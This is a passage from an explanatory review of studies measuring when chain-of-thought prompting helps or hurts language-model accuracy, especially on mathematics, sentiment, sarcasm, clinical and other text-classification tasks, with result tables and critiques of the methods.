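Sprague and colleagues do not count the 0.7-point difference as a win for chain of thought, because it uses more computation. The difference may also partly reflect how researchers choose tasks. Those promoting a new kind of chain of thought have a reason to pick tasks where reasoning helps, though those promoting a rival method have a reason to pick tasks where it doesn't. An average close to zero can also combine gains on some tasks with losses on others, such as GPT-3's gain on sports questions and its loss on CommonsenseQA.

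### Twenty datasets, fourteen models

The papers in the survey used many different prompts and scoring rules, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests, mainly comparing zero-shot chain of thought with zero-shot direct answering. The largest gain from chain of thought was 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 points on MATH, which has harder competition problems. The two prompts scored about the same on commonsense questions, language understanding and reading comprehension. Newer models have since replaced all 14 they tested, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

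"To CoT or not to CoT?" calls a problem symbolic if it translates naturally into an agreed formal system, as 12 × 4 translates into arithmetic. A CommonsenseQA question about where along a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day (at a waterfall) has no such translation. Some tasks fall in between. In the murder mysteries of the MuSR dataset, the murderer is whoever had a motive, the means and an opportunity. That rule is simple logic, but the model has to judge from a story whether, say, an old quarrel amounts to a motive. Chain of thought brought moderate gains on these mysteries.

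For the 13 datasets in their commonsense, knowledge and "soft reasoning" categories, the researchers tested whether each gain was larger than chance would explain. Testing 14 models on these datasets gave 182 comparisons, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00027. Only 59 gains passed, although a threshold this strict will miss some small but real gains. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 26 of the 59, out of a possible 28. Ten were on StrategyQA, which was designed to reward splitting a question into steps, and six were on MuSR. Gemma 2 9B's result, described earlier, shows that a gain on StrategyQA can also come from direct answers that contain no usable label.

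Worked examples had little effect on the broad pattern of which tasks gained from step-by-step prompting, though they can change a single result, as they did for Mistral 7B on StrategyQA.

### The equals sign

MMLU consists of four-option questions on subjects from law to physics. To find out where chain of thought improved accuracy, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. On the others, chain of thought and direct answering were almost equally accurate.

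The test is crude because it sorts questions partly by what the model wrote and misses any calculation that the model did in words. But it compares questions with the same answer format. A physics problem and a history question both end in a letter from A to D, and reasoning helped mostly with the physics. So a label as the answer format is a poor predictor of whether reasoning will help. Among the questions without mathematics, the researchers found no feature that predicted a gain.

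### Planning and execution

Sprague and colleagues divide a written solution into planning, which is setting the problem up, and execution, which is working it out. They separated these steps on two sets of logic problems, GSM8K, and a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people and Kelly says this figure is 20% too high. Planning means writing a formula such as 48 / 1.2, and execution means calculating the answer, 40.

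The model first wrote a plan as a short Python program or, for logic problems, as a list of formal statements. In one condition, it then had to answer immediately. In another, it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third, the researchers ran the plan in ordinary software, such as a Python interpreter.

On many datasets and models, most of the gain came from working through the steps, and only a small part came from making a plan and then answering immediately. Software usually did better than chain of thought, which the researchers describe as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

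This would explain the result with the equals sign. It also suggests why reasoning might do little to help classify a film review, since a model that has noted the complaints and the recommendation has nothing left to calculate. However, the experiment covered only mathematics and logic, so it does not explain why there are so few gains elsewhere. Sprague and colleagues say it is unclear whether teaching models other ways of deliberating, such as eliminating options one at a time, would help with commonsense questions, or whether the models' training data sets a limit.

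### The exceptions

The survey found some large gains outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic. Sprague and colleagues examined the ten papers with the largest of these gains and found hidden calculation or logic in several. BIG-Bench Hard showed the largest gain. One of its tasks gives directions and asks whether a person who follows them ends up back at the start. The answer is yes or no, but finding it requires counting steps.

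Another exception is the moral scenarios task in MMLU. Each question describes two unrelated situations, and each option combines a verdict on one with a verdict on the other. Step-by-step prompting lets the model judge one situation at a time instead of both at once. The same applies to a classifier that must return two tags in one answer, though asking for each tag separately might help just as much.

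Other exceptions are harder to explain away, and a few look like ordinary text classification. Chain of thought helped on the Commitment Bank, where the task is to read a short passage and judge whether the speaker accepts a claim mentioned in it. It also helped a lot with rating dialogues, but that dataset is proprietary, and papers in the same survey found no improvement on a similar task, scoring essays.

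### From exam questions to text classification

None of the 20 datasets in the experiments involves labelling texts by sentiment or topic, and most are multiple choice. They are good evidence about one part of a classifier's job, choosing among plausible options when there is nothing to calculate, and reasoning rarely helped much with that.

Multiple-choice scores are less informative about other parts of classification. Each exam question comes with its own options, one of which is written to be correct, whereas a classifier applies the same few labels to thousands of texts. The difficulty often lies in deciding where one label ends and the next begins, such as whether a complaint about late delivery makes a product review negative. Multiple-choice scores also can't show how reasoning affects accuracy on a rare label, because the letters A to D have no fixed meaning across questions.

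Some classification tasks involve calculation. For example, a shop might label refund requests as valid if the customer paid more than $50 and wrote within 30 days of the purchase. Choosing between the two labels requires subtracting dates, so based on the results above, step-by-step prompting should improve accuracy here much more than it would for sentiment classification.

### When models reason unasked

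Many newer models write out reasoning with no instruction to do so, which raises the issue of whether the instruction still adds anything. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a report from the Wharton business school, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They used three prompts. One told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking. Another said "Think step by step." The third added no instruction and also dropped the required answer format. (The report traces the technique of telling a model to think step by step to Wei, the mix-up described earlier.)

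The researchers asked every question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per model and prompt. That let them count the questions a model got right every single time as well as its average accuracy. This is how the step-by-step prompt compared with the direct one:

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Change in questions right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Significant fall |
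| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4% (not significant) | Significant fall |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between the largest and smallest gains | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o | Between the largest and smallest gains | No significant change |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | +2.9% | No significant change |
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | +3.1% | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning model) | −3.3% | −13.1% |

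(The published summary does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

Step-by-step prompting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less consistent. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly in 25 of 25 runs and a hard one in 5 of 25 without reasoning, but in 24 and 10 runs with it. Its average rises from 60% to 68%, but it no longer answers either question correctly every time. Meincke and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that reasoning can cause errors on easy questions the model would otherwise have got right. The same changes would be less favorable on a classification task made up mostly of easy items. A majority vote over several runs would usually correct the errors on the easy question, since the model still gets it right in 24 of 25 runs.

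The step-by-step prompt added 5 to 15 seconds per request for the non-reasoning models and 10 to 20 seconds for the reasoning models.

Part of the gain for ordinary models probably comes from the direct prompt keeping them from reasoning. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction, many of the models reasoned anyway, and asking those models to reason made little difference. Reasoning models reason before answering under both prompts, so for them the comparison tests only a change in wording. The researchers conclude that the instruction is most useful with older or smaller models that don't reason by default. All eight models they tested now have successors, and GPQA has no tasks like sorting tweets or emails.

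### Do worked exemplars still add anything?

The instruction is cheap to try, whereas somebody has to write or choose worked exemplars. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested both on GSM8K. The paper appeared in August 2026, but its three models date from 2024. One of them, Mathstral-7B, is a specialist in mathematics. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent:

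| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight worked exemplars from GSM8K | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight worked exemplars that the model wrote | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

The instruction to think first added 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen and 14.1 for Llama. One printed example may show why Llama gained so much. Given only a question about how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, Llama began with the wrong answer, "16 liters", then worked out the correct figure of 15, but then went back to 16. The instruction makes a model less likely to begin with an answer before working through the problem.

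Mathstral scored more than ten points lower with human-written exemplars from the benchmark's own training set than with the bare question. The loss disappeared when the exemplars were solutions Mathstral had written in response to the step-by-step instruction. The steps in the human solutions were correct, so their style seems to have caused the loss. Pushkin and colleagues argue that copying an unfamiliar style and format distracts a model from the problem. In a weaker model, the benefit of guidance can outweigh the distraction. Llama did much better with the human exemplars than with the question alone, and better still with the step-by-step instruction.

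The method of extracting answers could have distorted the results of this experiment too. With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% when answers were extracted by searching for the dataset's own answer marker, and 86.9% when they were extracted with a follow-up prompt for the number.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether better exemplars would help. They chose exemplars by several published methods, such as picking the most complex or most varied solutions, but the prompt without exemplars did as well or better in most cases. Exemplars written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, beat the traditional ones but seldom beat having none. Exemplars stopped helping at a fairly small model size; they improved Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, but the version with three billion did best without them.

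All of these results come from mathematics problems and open models of at most 72 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues used logic problems whose answers are labels, and on those, worked examples helped one of the two newest models and slightly hurt the other. Examples may also help more with classification than with mathematics, because the right label, unlike the answer to a sum, can depend on who is using the model. A company decides for itself what counts as a complaint, and a few examples can show the model its definition.

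### What developers advise

In *Reasoning best practices*, now a legacy document, which covers o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says that telling reasoning models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* does not mention step-by-step prompting.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, describes asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback for when a model's built-in thinking is off. It also says that when thinking is on, a general request such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by a person. Kojima's exact design, which places the step-by-step instruction at the start of the model's answer, no longer works from the 4.6 generation onwards, because Anthropic's interface returns an error if a user tries to begin the answer for the model.

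The companies disagree about exemplars. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI advised trying a prompt without them first. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including them, mostly to show the model the right format and scope, but not so many that the model copies them too closely. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* adds that exemplars can improve accuracy in reasoning models, and recommends spelling out steps only if a general instruction fails. Anthropic says worked exemplars shape the model's own thinking, and suggests giving each one as a problem, a method and an answer.

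Google and OpenAI advise using little reasoning for classification. Google lists it among the easy tasks that need no thinking, and gives the example of deciding whether an email asks for a meeting or just gives information. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* includes classification among the tasks for which users might turn reasoning off when speed is critical. OpenAI also warns that more reasoning can make results worse, and tells users to increase it only if their own tests show a gain. Neither company gives accuracy figures for classification. The advice is weak evidence about harder tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or assigning legal categories, because OpenAI's reason is speed and Google's example is very easy.

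Users of the strongest models may be unable to follow it anyway, because several of them have no setting that turns reasoning off:

| Model | Lowest setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Low |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Thinking always on, with adjustable effort |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off, except at the highest effort levels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low |
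| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal, which may still allow a little reasoning |

Models whose reasoning is "always on" do not necessarily reason about every message. According to Anthropic, its models skip thinking on easy requests, although Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort. In the company's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Experimenters also cannot compare GPT-6 Astra's label probabilities, because OpenAI supplies token probabilities only when reasoning is off. With such models, they can still compare low effort with high effort and count the reasoning tokens under each.

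## What happens to accuracy on ordinary text classification?

Guo and colleagues report the classification accuracy figures that Google and OpenAI leave out. They tested whether the prompt "Let's think step by step" helps models sort news items by topic, sort questions by the type of answer they need, and detect sentiment, irony and sarcasm.

### Nine models on five tasks

Each prompt contained the text, the list of labels and an instruction to output exactly one of them. For the chain-of-thought condition, Guo and colleagues added the step-by-step instruction. They used no exemplars, so this is Kojima's design, except that a single prompt produces both the reasoning and the label. They sampled at a temperature of 0.9, allowed up to 512 tokens, and report averages over five runs. (They mention ten models in the abstract but list nine.)

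Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first with direct answering and then with the instruction:

| Model | News topic | Question type | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 → 86.9 | 86.3 → 84.7 | 92.8 → 93.3 | 67.1 → 66.5 | 55.5 → 55.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.4 → 79.6 | 72.5 → 69.7 | 91.1 → 91.1 | 46.7 → 61.3 | 28.6 → 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 → 81.9 | 82.2 → 76.4 | 90.9 → 90.6 | 72.0 → 62.0 | 77.5 → 56.2 |
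| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 → 84.1 | 80.2 → 78.9 | 92.1 → 90.6 | 49.1 → 66.5 | 32.1 → 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.3 → 84.7 | 86.3 → 87.0 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 71.6 → 76.5 | 58.8 → 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 → 86.5 | 93.0 → 92.6 | 94.5 → 95.2 | 85.4 → 85.5 | 82.8 → 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.6 → 85.0 | 88.1 → 87.6 | 94.4 → 94.3 | 79.3 → 74.8 | 74.9 → 72.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 84.9 → 86.8 | 87.9 → 90.7 | 94.7 → 93.7 | 71.7 → 70.9 | 61.4 → 62.3 |
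| Qwen3-Max | 87.9 → 88.7 | 90.2 → 89.9 | 94.8 → 94.6 | 79.0 → 77.1 | 68.3 → 68.9 |
| **Average change** | +1.9 | −1.0 | −0.2 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| **Models that lost accuracy** | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 45 pairs. Guo and colleagues describe the gains on large models as limited but consistent, typically 1 to 3%. That fits DeepSeek-V3.2, but GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max were slightly less accurate on average with the instruction. The mean change for the five large models was +0.4 points.

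Many of the differences are small. On sentiment, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points, or 13 of the 872 sentences. Guo and colleagues report a news test set of 7,600 items, but all 18 news scores in the table are consistent with three runs on 500 items. If so, GPT-5.2's loss on news topics would be only six items.

Accuracy losses were most common when models classified questions by type. For "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", a model chose the official label, "human", when it answered directly, but switched to "description" after reasoning. But on a question about the deepest lake in the US, reasoning corrected the label from "entity" to "location".

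### Do subjective tasks gain more?

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for tasks they call subjective (sentiment, irony and sarcasm) than for those they call objective (news topics and question types). Irony and sarcasm have the highest average gains in the table, but two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, account for all of those gains. Without these models, the average change is −1.9 points on both tasks.

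The median change, which is less sensitive to a few extreme results, is +1.9 points on news topics, +0.7 on sarcasm, −0.1 on sentiment and −0.6 on irony. The typical model therefore gained most on news topics, an objective task. A task's subjectivity seems to be a poor guide to whether the instruction will help.

Both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B also scored below 50% on irony and sarcasm when they answered directly, which is worse than random guessing.

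### Too much sarcasm

The sarcasm scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common sarcasm is in the test set. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes the set, which contains 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 non-sarcastic ones, each labelled by the person who wrote it. A classifier that always answered "not sarcastic" would score 85.7%, higher than any sarcasm score in the table above.

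Accuracy and macro-F1 together reveal roughly how often each model used the label "sarcastic", assuming that all of its outputs contained a usable label. These are estimates for the four models whose accuracy changed most, rounded to the nearest ten texts. The last column applies the same error rates to a test set that is half sarcastic:

| Model | Sarcastic texts found (of 200) | Other texts flagged (of 1,200) | Accuracy if half were sarcastic |
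|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 200 → 190 | 1,000 → 690 | 58% → 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 → 170 | 950 → 550 | 60% → 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 → 190 | 560 → 450 | 72% → 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 → 190 | 210 → 610 | 66% → 72% |

Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B labelled nearly every text sarcastic when they answered directly. They used that label less often after reasoning, which greatly raised their accuracy because most of the texts are not sarcastic. On an evenly split test set, Qwen3-8B would have gained about 10 points instead of 26.5. Those 10 points are a real improvement, since a model that switched some of its labels to "not sarcastic" at random would have moved closer to 50% on that test set.

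Reasoning had the opposite effect on Llama-3.1-8B. With reasoning, the model found nearly twice as many of the sarcastic texts but wrongly flagged almost three times as many of the non-sarcastic ones. Its accuracy fell by 21 points, but would have risen by about 6 if half the texts had been sarcastic. Someone who wants to catch as much sarcasm as possible might still prefer reasoning, even though it makes accuracy and macro-F1 much lower.

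DeepSeek-V3.2 is the clearest success, because it found slightly more sarcasm and also raised fewer false alarms.

Class balance does not fully explain the changes in accuracy. *iSarcasm* (2019) describes the full collection of irony tweets as balanced. On the irony test, Llama-3.1-8B lost 10 points, while Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B gained 15 and 17 points.

### More chains, longer chains and their cost

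Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several chains, was less accurate than direct answering in 11 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for a single chain. On question types, the average change in accuracy went from −1.0 to +1.1 points. Some of this improvement probably comes from the voting itself, since Guo and colleagues compared the majority vote with single direct answers sampled at a high temperature. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on sarcasm still fell from 77.5% to 60.0% with self-consistency.

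Six of the models were also tested with a reasoning limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 512. This longer reasoning was less accurate than direct answering in 8 of the 30 model-task pairs. Kimi-K2 benefited most from the extra length on sarcasm, scoring 77.2%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary step-by-step prompting. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each lost accuracy on three of the five tasks.

Another method, tree of thoughts, explores several next steps at each stage of reasoning and keeps the most promising branch. It reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news topics from 83.1% to 49.2%, but raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sarcasm to 80.3%.

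The following table shows the cost for two models. Tokens are totals for one run through a test set, in thousands, and both measures are averages over the five tasks:

| Method | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-8B: macro-F1 | GPT-5.2: tokens | GPT-5.2: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 72 | 65.8 | 82 | 87.3 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 124 | 73.9 | 170 | 87.1 |
| Longer reasoning | 278 | 78.3 | 299 | 89.0 |
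| Self-consistency | 582 | 78.0 | 1,058 | 87.7 |
| Tree of thoughts | 2,192 | 69.4 | 1,405 | 88.0 |

For GPT-5.2, the step-by-step instruction doubled the number of tokens but did not improve average accuracy. Longer reasoning raised accuracy by 1.7 points and used 3.7 times as many tokens, while self-consistency raised it by 0.4 points and used 13 times as many. Qwen3-8B gained much more from reasoning, but nearly all of the gain came from irony and sarcasm, where its accuracy without reasoning was below chance.

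Exemplars can change the effect of reasoning on a task. Guo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.2 with four exemplars, without specifying whether these included any reasoning. Here is how much reasoning changed accuracy with and without them:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, no exemplars | Qwen3-8B, four exemplars | GPT-5.2, no exemplars | GPT-5.2, four exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | +5.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
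| Question type | −1.2 | +9.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment | −1.5 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Irony | +17.4 | +16.5 | +0.1 | +2.3 |
| Sarcasm | +26.5 | +28.3 | +0.1 | +2.1 |

On news topics, four exemplars raised Qwen3-8B's direct accuracy from 78.5% to 86.0%, a larger gain than reasoning had given. Adding reasoning to the exemplars then lowered accuracy slightly. On question-type classification, the exemplars lowered direct accuracy by 3 points but raised accuracy with reasoning by 8 points.

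### Did the models really answer directly?

These comparisons assume that a model told to output only a label does so. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer and show no working, but about a third of the answers were still long. In a sample of the long answers on mathematics, roughly two thirds contained reasoning.

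Ariel and colleagues got answers without reasoning by writing the start of the model's answer and cutting it off after 16 more tokens. Chain of thought raised one commercial model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 16.0 points over these answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when simply asked to be direct.

Their questions came from mathematics, logic and question answering, so models may be better at following an instruction to answer directly when the answer is a single word such as "sports". If some of the direct answers in TextReasoningBench did contain reasoning, the true effects of reasoning, both good and bad, could be larger than those in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most doubtful case, because it's a reasoning model and may have reasoned under both prompts. Forcing the answer would be an easy fix for classification, since most labels are only a word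 or two long.

### Two, five and 27 sentiment labels

Many recent models have built-in reasoning that can be switched on and off, so the same model can be tested both ways. Huang and Wang (2026) did this with seven small and medium-sized open models in *Task Complexity Matters*. The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, product reviews on a five-point scale, and social media posts with one of 27 emotions. Any examples in the prompts showed labels without reasoning.

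These are the average changes in F1 when reasoning was switched on. The last column uses the best number of exemplars for each model and mode, from none to 50:

| Task | No exemplars | Models that improved | Best number of exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 labels) | +0.5 | 5 of 7 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews (5 labels) | +0.5 | 3 of 7 | −3.0 |
| Emotions (27 labels) | +4.3 | 6 of 7 | +3.4 |

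Reasoning helped most with the 27 emotions, where the model has to separate similar emotions such as annoyance and anger. Scores on this task were low, mostly between 30 and 47. Results varied most on the product reviews, from a loss of 10.2 points for Granite 3.3-2B to a gain of 12.2 for Magistral-24B. Magistral's gain became a loss of 0.9 points when each mode had its best number of exemplars.

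Huang and Wang attribute the pattern to the number of labels. The three datasets also differ in subject, length and style, so the number of labels may not be the cause.

Their headline result is that reasoning lowers F1 on two-label sentiment classification by up to 19.9 points. But that figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which were trained differently, and the gap disappears when both are given exemplars. Comparisons within a single model show almost no effect on the film reviews. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) also found that chain-of-thought prompting made very little difference.

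### Financial news

A clearer loss on sentiment comes from Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*. They gave three OpenAI models 4,845 sentences from financial news to label as positive, negative or neutral, without exemplars. People with financial knowledge had labelled each sentence according to how they expected the news to affect the share price. Asking for a short chain of reasoning lowered accuracy for all three models:

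| Model | Direct answering | Short reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 67.4% | 65.6% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy fell because it mislabelled more neutral sentences. Neutral sentences wrongly labelled positive rose from 14.4% to 21.1% of the whole dataset, and those wrongly labelled negative rose from 4.0% to 7.8%. Its share of correctly labelled positive sentences rose slightly.

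Reasoning lowered scores even on sentences that people find difficult, where one might expect it to help most, though the losses were smaller there. On sentences where only 50 to 65% of the annotators agreed, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.561 to 0.548, compared with a fall from 0.895 to 0.841 on sentences where they all agreed.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also tried a prompt that asks for the label first and an explanation afterwards. On the unanimous sentences, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.890 with direct answering, 0.830 with the label first and 0.776 with the reasoning first. About half of the apparent harm from reasoning therefore occurs even when the model writes no reasons before the label. An explanation written after the label cannot affect it, so this part of the drop may come from the wording of the prompts, or from the model choosing a label differently when it has been asked to explain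 its choice.

### Hospitals, moderators and annotators

The largest study in a specialist field is *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using material such as hospital notes and online consultations. It compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with one that asked for step-by-step analysis first. The paper cites Wei for the step-by-step instruction, but its prompts contain no exemplars. Scores were lower with the step-by-step prompt for 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. No model gained more than 2.2 points.

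The prompt's wording does not seem to explain the drop. Wu and colleagues tried four more pairs of prompts on four models, and reasoning lowered the score every time. But the scores combine classification with other work, such as extracting drug names or answering questions, so they don't show how much accuracy fell on classification alone. Some of the loss may also come from unusable outputs. For one analysis, the researchers had to select models that gave a valid response at least 90% of the time when reasoning.

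Content moderation requires a model to apply written rules to what people post. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for this, compares GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking worsened nearly all the main scores on one task and brought small, inconsistent gains on another. The researchers recommend turning it off for moderation based on explicit rules, though two models are a narrow basis for that advice.

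Results for stance detection and expert annotation are closer to neutral. In Burnham's stance test, described earlier, GPT-4 lost only a little accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the best models that did not use built-in reasoning, on five datasets that require expert knowledge. The reasoning models were often slightly more accurate, but the difference was significant by McNemar's test in only one of the four sets of comparisons, and within that set on only two of the five datasets.

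### Moral scenarios and stereotypes

Sprague and colleagues found that reasoning helped on the moral scenarios in MMLU, among other tasks. But Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, had found that the step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy on these scenarios from 57.1% to 53.2%. They did better with a prompt designed for the task, which had the model ask and answer "what if" questions about each scenario before judging it.

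The step-by-step instruction can also make a model less likely to answer "unknown" when that is the correct answer. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, asked GPT-3 models questions about social groups. The correct answer was "unknown" because nothing in the question favoured one group. With the instruction, the models chose a stereotyped answer more often. A classifier with a label such as "neutral" or "not enough information" could have the same problem, and GPT-4.1's errors on neutral financial news look similar.

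### Prompts built for classification

Almost all of these results come from a general instruction to reason, without worked exemplars. Reasoning might do better if the prompt told the model what kind of reasoning the task needs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, propose a method of this kind called CARP, short for "clue and reasoning prompting". The model goes through three steps:

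1. It lists clues in the text, such as keywords, tone and references.
2. It reasons from those clues, taking account of things like negation and irony.
3. It chooses a label.

One example is a film review that reads only "press the delete key". Answering directly, the model labelled it "neutral", which was not one of the options. With "Let's think step by step", the model concluded that the text contained no sentiment and that it could not choose a label. With CARP, it listed "delete key" as a clue, reasoned that deleting suggests disapproval, and answered "negative".

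The full method uses worked exemplars, so it is closer to Wei's design than to Kojima's. Writing clues and reasoning by hand for a whole training set would take far too long, so Sun and colleagues had a language model write them from each text and its correct label. For each new text, a smaller model they had fine-tuned on the task picked the most similar training examples as exemplars.

CARP reached 97.4% accuracy on SST-2 and 96.4% on AG News, beating the previous best results by 1.2 and 0.7 points. It also set records on two of the three other benchmarks. These are strong results for a prompted model, but they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because CARP also searches the whole labelled training set for exemplars similar to the text being classified. The labels of those exemplars may reveal much of the answer.

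A prompt designed for one kind of classification does not always improve performance on it. Bagging of cues, a method designed for sarcasm detection, has the model collect several separate cues and combine the labels they suggest. When Guo and colleagues tested it, five of the nine models did worse than with direct answering on both irony and sarcasm. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.5% to 33.4% on sarcasm, while Kimi-K2 rose from 61.4% to 72.1%.

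Good reasoning can help a great deal when the meaning of a text depends on an unstated step. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests moderation models on hostile posts that avoid openly hateful language. Detection improved for every model when the researchers added the post's unstated premise, and improved again when they added the general principle linking that premise to the hostile conclusion. Because the researchers supplied these steps, it remains unclear how often a model would find them if simply told to think step by step.

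Models can also be trained to produce more suitable reasoning. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trained small models to analyse scientific arguments, with and without written reasoning in the training data. Accuracy at detecting claims was 93.5% with the reasoning and much lower without it. Including the reasoning made little difference to accuracy at classifying types of evidence.

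## What happens when the category must be learned from examples?

In nearly all of these tests, the labels were words the models already understood, such as "sarcastic" or "positive". But some categories have no ready definition. A support team may have a folder of tickets it treated as urgent but no written rule for what counts as urgent, so a classifier has to work out the category from the tickets. Two studies published in 2025 come close to this. Most of their prompts gave examples but not the rule behind them, and models usually did better when they answered directly than when they reasoned first.

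### Tasks on which thinking harms people

Psychologists have found several tasks that people perform worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used these findings to look for tasks on which chain of thought would hurt models' performance. They picked six kinds of task and rebuilt one experiment of each kind on a much larger scale.

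They did not expect all six effects to carry over to language models. Some of the human losses seem to come from the limits of language or from a habit of looking for simple rules, and a model trained on human text probably shares both. Others come from a short memory or a lack of training in logic, which don't limit a language model in the same way.

The prompts for reasoning used an instruction and no worked exemplars. (The paper describes adding "Let's think step by step" as the "most original" chain-of-thought method, the mix-up described earlier.)

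### Strings from an artificial grammar

The first task is true classification with two labels. A finite-state grammar is like a map of one-way streets, each marked with a letter, and a string belongs to the grammar if its letters spell out a route from the entrance to the exit. In a small made-up grammar, T leads in, P can loop any number of times, and S leads out. TS, TPS and TPPPS belong to this grammar, but TPSP does not. The grammars in the study had six junctions, and many of them would be hard to describe in a sentence.

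People can learn to recognise such strings without being able to say how. In a 1993 experiment by Fallshore and Schooler, participants who had to verbalise did worse, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some studies of this kind find no such harm.

The experiment with models used 100 randomly generated grammars. Each prompt listed 15 strings that belonged to a grammar and asked whether one new string followed the same rules. There were 44 new strings per grammar, or 4,400 in all. Half belonged to the grammar, and the other half were valid strings with one letter changed. The direct prompt allowed only "Yes" or "No", while the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason first. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

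| Model | Direct answering | Reasoning first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |

Seven of the eight models lost accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4o lost far more than the others (the median loss was about 4 points), but the weaker models were already so close to chance that their accuracy could not fall much further. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 15.9 points above chance to 7.1, so with reasoning it lost more than half of the accuracy it had gained from the examples.

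The losses persisted when Liu and colleagues simplified the grammars to five, four and three junctions. Prompts that steered the model towards kinds of reasoning better suited to the task recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

### The 36.3-point drop

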